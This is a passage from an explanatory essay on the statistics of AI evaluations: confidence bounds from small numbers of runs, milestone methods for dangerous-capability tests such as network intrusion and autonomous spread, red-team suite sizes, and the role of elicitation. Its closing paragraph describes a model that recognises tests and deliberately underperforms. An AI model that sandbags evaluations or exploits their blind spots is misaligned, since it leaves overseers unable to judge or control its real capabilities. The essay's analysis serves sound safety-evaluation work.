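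Harder tasks make models fail often enough to measure a 50% horizon, but they make a 99% horizon harder to measure. They cost more to build and run, and evaluators can pay fewer people to complete them for comparison. Grading is also less certain. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Human judges of such work would have to agree more than 99% of the time before anyone could use their verdicts to establish 99% reliability.

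### The same limit in aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers reached similar conclusions about critical systems long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would be expected to take more than a million years. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the expected time is still 114 years.

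Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) used Bayesian statistics to show that if testers have almost no prior information about the failure rate and a system has run for some time without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. A system therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of surviving another billion hours. Similarly, if an AI model succeeds in all n runs, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next n runs will all succeed. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy, that is 52%.

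Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (2.996 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

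A 99% success rate is modest by these standards, and 299 runs of an inexpensive task are easy to arrange. The older results apply directly when a failure could be catastrophic, or when a model does a task so often that even rare failures add up. For example, an agent that processes 10,000 orders a day with 99% reliability gets about 100 wrong each day.

### Ways round the limit

Evaluators can support a claim of high reliability in several ways without running long tasks hundreds of times, but each way requires an assumption that they can't confirm from the runs alone.

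**Testing many short tasks.** Thousands of short runs cost little and can establish 99% reliability on short tasks of the kind tested. Applying the result to long tasks assumes that they involve no new kinds of failure, which may not hold. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas in a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix can reveal new problems. Results may not carry over between subjects either. Kwa reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks.

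**Multiplying per-step reliability.** An agent that completes each step with 99% probability will finish a 32-step attack such as The Last Ones with probability 0.99^32, or 72%. To finish 99% of the time, it needs 99.97% reliability per step. Showing this takes about 9,540 steps without a failure, as many as in 298 complete runs, so counting steps saves nothing unless the evaluator can test them separately at lower cost. The multiplication also assumes that steps fail independently. If an early mistake makes later steps harder, the estimate can be badly wrong, and if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, the estimate is too low. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several independently written versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates, because tests could not establish that the versions would fail independently at very low failure rates.

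**Extrapolating a fitted curve.** METR's formula can give a 99% time horizon as easily as a 50% one. The table applies it to Opus 4.6, using METR's real results and the altered results, in which every run under 15 minutes succeeded. The last column is extrapolated from the two published horizons.

| Results used | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | about 19 seconds |
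| Altered | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 minutes |

The change lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter but raises the 99% horizon more than tenfold. The extrapolation is reliable only if the curve has the right shape near 100%, where there are few failures to check it against. Even people may not have a meaningful 99% horizon on this scale, since they fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times, according to research on human error that METR cites.

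**Using evidence from deployment.** A model in daily use can produce more runs than any test. If a company logs 10,000 runs with 50 failures, the lower confidence bound on the success rate is 99.4%. But if its staff notice only half of the failures, there were actually 100, and the observed rate should have been 99.0%, exactly the threshold. The company also has to assume that future work will resemble past work and that the model won't change. Success rates can vary widely with the type of work. *Research acceleration* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

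Deployment data can also correct an optimistic benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimate is about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are more than 30 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because specialists can do a task much faster than the people METR timed. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on the benchmark figure for its own work. When failures could kill someone, gathering evidence through deployment has the further drawback of exposing people to that risk.

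For some systems, engineers can prove mathematically that the output is correct for a defined class of inputs, so testing only has to cover the rest. If the proof covers 90% of the inputs that occur in use, an overall success rate above 99% requires a success rate above 90% on the remaining inputs. Establishing that takes 29 runs without a failure, instead of the 299 needed without the proof. The proof has to apply to the system actually in use, and its definition of a correct output has to match what users need. The 90% share also has to hold in practice. If only 80% of real inputs fall within the proved class, a 10% failure rate on the rest gives an overall failure rate of 2%, twice the intended limit.

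## What does it show when a model never succeeds?

In April 2026, AISI reported that the first tested version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes the systems that run industrial equipment. If the model made ten attempts, as it did on The Last Ones, ten failures show with 95% confidence only that its true success rate was below about 26%. For a dangerous capability, this upper bound matters more than the lower one because the worry is that the model can do more than it did in the test.

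The calculation mirrors the one for a perfect record. A model with true success rate p fails all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every run fails, the upper bound on the success rate is 45% after five runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The lower bound is 0% regardless of the number of runs.

### How a low rate adds up over many attempts

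A 1% success rate is too low to be useful to a company, but it can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The same formula turns the upper bound for one attempt into an upper bound for many. After n failures in n runs, the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is, with 95% confidence, at most

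1 − 0.05^(m/n).

If a model fails all n attempts, a success rate at the 95% upper confidence bound would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in n more attempts. Ten failures in ten attempts therefore can't rule out a model that has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for at least one success in 100 attempts |
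|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.051% | 5.0% |

To show that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, the evaluator has to show that the success rate per attempt is below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 1 in 1,950. That takes 5,841 runs without a success, about 58 for every attempt the attacker might make. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the test would cost about $980,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since failing runs often continue to the limit.

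A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior is less demanding. After n failures and no successes, it gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for at least one success in the next m attempts. For the next 100 attempts, that probability is 90% after ten failures and falls below 5% after 1,900.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and have the same success rate. Suppose instead that a model always breaks into 1% of networks and never into the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen network then have only a 1% chance of producing any success. An attacker who tries 100 different randomly chosen networks still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

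### The milestone method

Nobody will run a 15-hour task 5,841 times. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed getting more information from each run by testing the parts of a task separately. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, start the agent several times from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete, and record how often it passes.
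3. Multiply the success rates to estimate the rate for the whole task.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its success rate on the whole task is 1%. In 100 complete runs, about 90 fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second, and there is a 37% chance that all 100 fail. If the evaluator instead starts 100 runs at each milestone, about ten succeed at each. The standard error of the estimated success rate on the whole task falls from 1.0 percentage points to 0.43, and the 200 shorter runs may cost no more than the 100 complete ones.

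The method can also give a low upper bound when the agent passes no milestones. Phuong and colleagues used it to test whether models could spread on their own, for example by acquiring resources or setting up computers to run on. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits one of these tasks, "Implement paper", which has four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% credible upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability that a complete attempt succeeds.

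Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a 97.5% confidence bound of 8.8%, or about 1 in 11. The far lower figure depends on multiplying the milestone rates, which can greatly underestimate the success rate. For example, an agent might settle on a sound plan in 8% of runs, passing every milestone in those runs and none in the others. It would succeed at the whole task 8% of the time. Tested from prepared states, it would also pass each milestone 8% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 0.08^4, or about 1 in 24,000. This agent would have a 3.6% chance of failing all 40 of 40 milestone runs.

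An evaluator can reduce this problem by starting later milestones from states that the agent reached itself, because those runs preserve the sound plan. But if the agent never passes the first milestone, there are no such states, and a person has to write the starting point.

### Why milestone estimates can be too low

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with success rates on complete tasks. They used ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, mostly with GPT-4o, and ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times.

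At first, a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer for every milestone in the right order. Under this rule the estimates were good, and only one of the ten measured success rates fell outside its 97.5% interval. The second rule counted any run with a correct final answer, which is usually what matters in practice. Seven of the ten rates then fell outside their intervals, and the method consistently underestimated them.

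The estimates were too low because agents found routes that the milestones didn't allow for. The order of the answers hardly matters in a crossword, for example, and someone debugging a large program can often start with any of several faults. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strong natural order, which should have favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on complex real tasks. The models are old, but newer ones are at least about as likely to find a route that the evaluator overlooked.

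Phuong and colleagues also proposed a fallback, called expert best-of-N, for milestones that the agent never passes. At each step the model proposes several actions, the software ranks them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert picks the first that would make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even when the top-ranked action is right, so an agent that needs no help in ten steps gets an estimate of about 0.1%. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were far too low and barely correlated with the measured success rates.

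Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, because they make a capable model look safe. The milestone method is still useful for finding where an agent gets stuck, but its estimate is a convincing upper bound only for tasks where the agent can't reach the goal without passing through the milestones.

### What happens to progress after a failure

Even if the milestones are the only route, the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare an agent that returns to the start after every failure with one that keeps every milestone it has passed and retries only the next one.

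They apply both to the results from "Implement paper", where the agent failed ten times at each of four milestones. They ask, at a 97.5% confidence level, how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

| After a failure, the agent | Attempts covered by the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| returns to the start | 169 |
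| keeps its progress | 10 |

The 40 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, since the chance of 40 straight failures at that rate is 0.912^40, or 2.5%. An agent that returns to the start after each failure needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088^4, or 0.006%. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most about 166 × 0.006%, or 1%. A more exact computer calculation puts the chance at no more than about 1% for up to 185 attempts.

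An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, with any number of failures in between. If each attempt at a milestone has an 8.8% chance of success, the agent's chance of completing the task is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven and over 99.9% in 169. The 40 failures therefore support a claim of low risk if the agent gets ten or eleven attempts, but are compatible with near-certain success if it gets 169.

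Real attacks often resemble the second case, at least partly. An intruder who has taken over one computer can usually keep that access while trying to reach the next, unless defenders notice. To account for this, an evaluator may need to run far more tests. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that this requires about 1,200 failures if the agent always returns to the start and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

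Both calculations rely on the transport assumption, which is that at every point in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than its chance from the evaluator's prepared state. The test doesn't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, if it reaches a more favourable state than the evaluator prepared, or if several attempts succeed for a shared reason, as with the agent that sometimes finds a sound plan. The calculations also assume that the agent can't take a shortcut past a milestone, so the findings of Højmark and colleagues are evidence against these limits too.

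### How often test suites miss rare harmful outputs

The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. Evaluators send the chatbot a suite of dangerous requests and count the harmful replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often suites of various sizes would find no harmful outputs from a model that does produce them. The suites include StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, and a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench.

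| Prompts | Chance of finding nothing at a true harm rate of 1% | At a true harm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A suite of 313 prompts would miss a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 in almost three out of four tests. The evaluator needs 2,995 prompts to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. These figures depend only on the size of the suite and an assumed harm rate, not on the quality of the questions. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so it doesn't directly measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Prompts written from shared templates are also less informative than independent ones, which makes a miss more likely.

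Kaur still holds that clean results have some value. If two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are each tested on 520 prompts, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to produce no harmful output, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is the safer of the two. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, which is still a twofold difference, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce no harmful output, and a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

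A suite that collects one answer per prompt can also miss harmful answers to its own prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent StrongREJECT's 313 prompts to five small open models. When the models gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, they answered between 0.3% and 16.6% of the prompts harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose to between 17.9% and 99.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

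Some of this increase could come from grading errors, because another language model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself flag about 63% of the prompts. The lowest result, 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, suggests the judge's error rate is lower than that, at least on that model's answers. Evaluators searching for events this rare should still check the flagged answers by hand.

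Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small tests. If prompt i has a probability p_i of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer to n prompts is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

A few prompts with unusually high probabilities of producing a harmful answer often account for much of the total risk. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated this probability for each test prompt, even when a single answer would have been harmless, and extrapolated from the ten highest values to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

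This is an improvement on counting harmful answers, but an error of up to a factor of ten means that a forecast of 1% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluator, so it can't predict the effect of a new kind of attack.

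### The upper bound covers only the conditions tested

Claude Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems. AISI pointed this out when it published the result, and it also expected the model to do better on its simulated networks with a budget above 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint's successes on Cooling Tower came only a month later. Since the model had changed, they don't show that the older checkpoint could have succeeded too, but they are evidence that a record of failures may become outdated quickly.

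Elicitation is the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim describes only a test set-up if it leaves out the elicitation. It cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed when testers provide them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its scores as a conservative lower bound on what models can achieve with more computation, because it used one simple agent program and no elaborate search strategies.

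An upper bound of 26% from ten failures with a basic agent program therefore doesn't rule out six successes in ten runs with a better program. An attacker can use the better program, so evaluators who want to bound the danger have to test the strongest set-up an attacker could plausibly build.

Evaluators can't build every such set-up in advance. METR (2024) recommends starting with basic elicitation, then checking which of the remaining failures further work could easily fix. Suppose eight of ten failed runs ended because the agent program garbled the model's commands, a fault that an attacker could repair in an afternoon. If the fault occurred at random, only two runs tested the model's ability, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 78%.

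Kaur also suggests trying the same test on a model known to have the capability. If testers can get that model to show it in 90% of their campaigns, three failed campaigns against a new model are strong evidence that it lacks the capability, since all three would fail against a similarly capable model only once in 1,000 times. If testers succeed in only 20% of campaigns, ten campaigns would all fail 11% of the time. Each campaign counts as one run, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because testers base each prompt on the answers to earlier ones.

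This check assumes that the new model responds to testing as the known one does. The assumption fails if the new model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Such a model could fail every test run and still succeed in real use. More runs of the same kind would lower the calculated bound without making it any more relevant to the danger.
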